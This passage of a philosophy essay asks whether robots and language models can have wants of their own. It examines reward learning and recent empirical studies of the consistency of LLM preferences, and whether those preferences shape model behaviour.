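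Suppose engineers built a robot that gathered its own fuel and made its own spare parts. By this test, it might have a self and an interest in keeping itself going. But it might still have no wish of its own to help Ana. The wants that came from staying alive would concern fuel and spare parts, and visiting Ana might be a rule that somebody had added.

People have many wants that do nothing for their survival. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger acts on a want of her own, even though the donation does her body some harm. Self-maintenance may explain how anything can matter to a system, but it doesn't explain which of the system's wants are its own.

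### Goals learned from reward

The philosopher Patrick Butlin sets a less demanding standard. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), he argues that machines trained by reward can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. In an earlier paper, he contrasted them with systems that learn from corrected examples. A program learning to label photographs gets a correction for each label, and its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A program that learns from reward must account for how its actions change the situations it faces later. The care robot might learn to spend ten minutes at its dock in the early evening, although this earns no reward, because a full battery lets it answer more calls at night.

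The robot goes to the dock because going there led to more reward in its own past, not because an engineer wrote the visit into its program. This is a reason to call the goal the robot's rather than the engineer's. Butlin adds that we may reasonably say a system acts for reasons when it uses a model of its surroundings to search ahead for good results.

Somebody still has to define the reward. If the nurse starts rewarding visits to Ben, the robot will come to prefer Ben, and nothing in it will resist the change. Butlin's defenders can point out that people didn't choose what they find rewarding either, because evolution settled it. But evolution tied our rewards at least loosely to what is good for us. Sugar, for example, tastes good to us because it fed our ancestors. The nurse's reward is a number with no connection to the robot's condition. Reinforcement learning can therefore give a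 machine goals that it pursues in its own way, but reaching them may not do it any good.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

Developers don't write a ranking of outcomes into a language model, so if it has one, training produced it. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such rankings in 23 models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and had the models choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". They normally asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, then swapped the options and asked again.

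They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84, and the model should choose x about 17 times in 20. So a model can have a stable preference even though chance affects its individual answers.

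This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers tested further, each gave similar rankings across seven languages and when the spelling, punctuation or option labels were changed. Some rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

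Sometimes a model answered "A" regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. GPT-4o did it when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. They also found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. The car example is persuasive, but the better fit is weaker evidence, because averaging would cancel out a habit of answering "A" whatever its cause.

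Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o in *Randomness, Not Representation*. When every answer favoured one country or the other, the model's answers produced a ranking of 11 countries. When they added a neutral answer, the model chose "No preference" for every pair. They concluded that the ranking came largely from the form of the question.

Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. Developers train models to give acceptable answers, so the neutral answer could hide a real bias. But a forced ranking could also come from picking without a preference. A person who must repeatedly take one of two identical candies may always take the left one out of habit. Neither experiment can show which explanation is true of GPT-4o.

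Changes in presentation also affect how models answer survey questions. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes changing a question's emphasis by replacing "100 individuals are saved" with "200 individuals die", which is equivalent if 300 people are ill.

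In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the values they endorse. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in the abstract, then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to choose every time, the match between the two rankings varied widely. Allowing "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons improved the match, and for one large Llama model the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation close to or below zero for many models, because they made too few definite choices to give a reliable ranking. Reminding a model of its stated values before the dilemmas often made the match worse.

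A real preference should also extend to new cases. If a robot would rather help Ana within ten minutes than tidy the lounge, it should also prefer helping her within five minutes to tidying the lounge. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes, each in seven versions ranked from least to most desirable. Models compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as it improves, but on average the models met this standard in only 59.5 per cent of the series of comparisons. When they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

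A single small dip fails a whole series, so the 59.5 per cent figure overstates how disordered the models were. Most series rose overall. Ajavi and colleagues also used a temperature of 0, so their repetitions are little help in judging whether a preference survives random sampling. They found no steady improvement with model size. Allowing the three GPT-5.4 models to reason first made them more coherent, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

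Even a perfectly consistent ranking might have no effect on what a model does outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out the preferences of seven models well enough to predict about 94 per cent of their further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They promised the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Other language models judged the texts without seeing the promise.

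Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those written for one it ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could write better, since texts written after a direct appeal to do well won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons. Promised outcomes could also affect quality, as texts written when the sponsor would fund something harmful won only 40.5 per cent of the time against texts with no outcome attached. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful causes without using the models' own rankings, and developers had probably trained the models to avoid them.

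If a want is something that moves an agent to act, this is evidence that the rankings do not measure wants, though it isn't conclusive, because the experiment measured only the quality of writing. Zhou and Ackerman mention other work in which models' preferences did predict which donations the models recommended and what they refused to do. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the largest models gave their highest-ranked answer more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

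Stable preferences can also be changed by other people. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly and trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the assembly's votes. They report that the new preferences carried over to situations outside the training questions. This closely resembles Pereboom's third case, with researchers in place of Plum's community. None of these experiments tested whether a model endorsed its preferences or was better off when it got what it preferred.

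### Could chance loosen the designer's hold?

Suppose the engineer is uneasy about deciding what the care robot should value, so he sets its priority at the factory by sending a photon toward two detectors. The robot will always put preventing falls first if one detector clicks, and easing loneliness first if the other does. The engineer can truthfully say that he did not choose the robot's priority in caring for Ana.

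A robot doesn't choose a want set by a photon any more than it chooses one set by an engineer. The photon doesn't give the robot second-order volitions, make it more responsive to reasons or put anything at stake for it. It only changes the want's origin from an engineer's decision to an accident. Hobart's objection to uncaused acts of will seems to apply to uncaused wants too.

Mele made a similar point about Pereboom's cases by changing them so that the manipulation no longer guarantees the murder. What Plum does is then undetermined, but he is still being manipulated, and if the manipulation succeeds, he seems no more responsible than before.

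The engineer also keeps more control than he may think, because he sets the odds. If the photon has a 0.7 chance of putting falls first and the factory makes 1,000 robots, about 700 of them will favour people who have fallen. He can't tell what the next robot will want, but he can predict roughly how many will have each preference. If he used a source whose odds nobody knows, he would lose this control too, and the robots wouldn't gain any of it.

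Ordinary training already involves some chance. A neural network usually starts with random weights and is trained on examples in a random order, so two training runs with the same data can produce models with somewhat different preferences. The developers didn't choose those differences, but that is no reason to think the models did.

A girl whose parents want her to be a doctor might roll a die to pick another career and become a carpenter. The die frees her from her parents' plan, but carpentry becomes her own only if she finds that she likes it, has reasons to continue and would stop if those reasons went away. The die contributes to none of this, and medicine could have become her own in the same way if she had followed her parents' wishes.

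Chance could still help by supplying wants to try. The robot could generate new priorities at random, use each for a month and keep the ones that did best by some standard. It might end up with priorities that nobody at the factory had imagined, and its own experience would have helped to select them. But if the engineer wrote the standard, he would still influence which priorities survive. Using a second photon to select the standard would remove his influence without transferring it to the robot.
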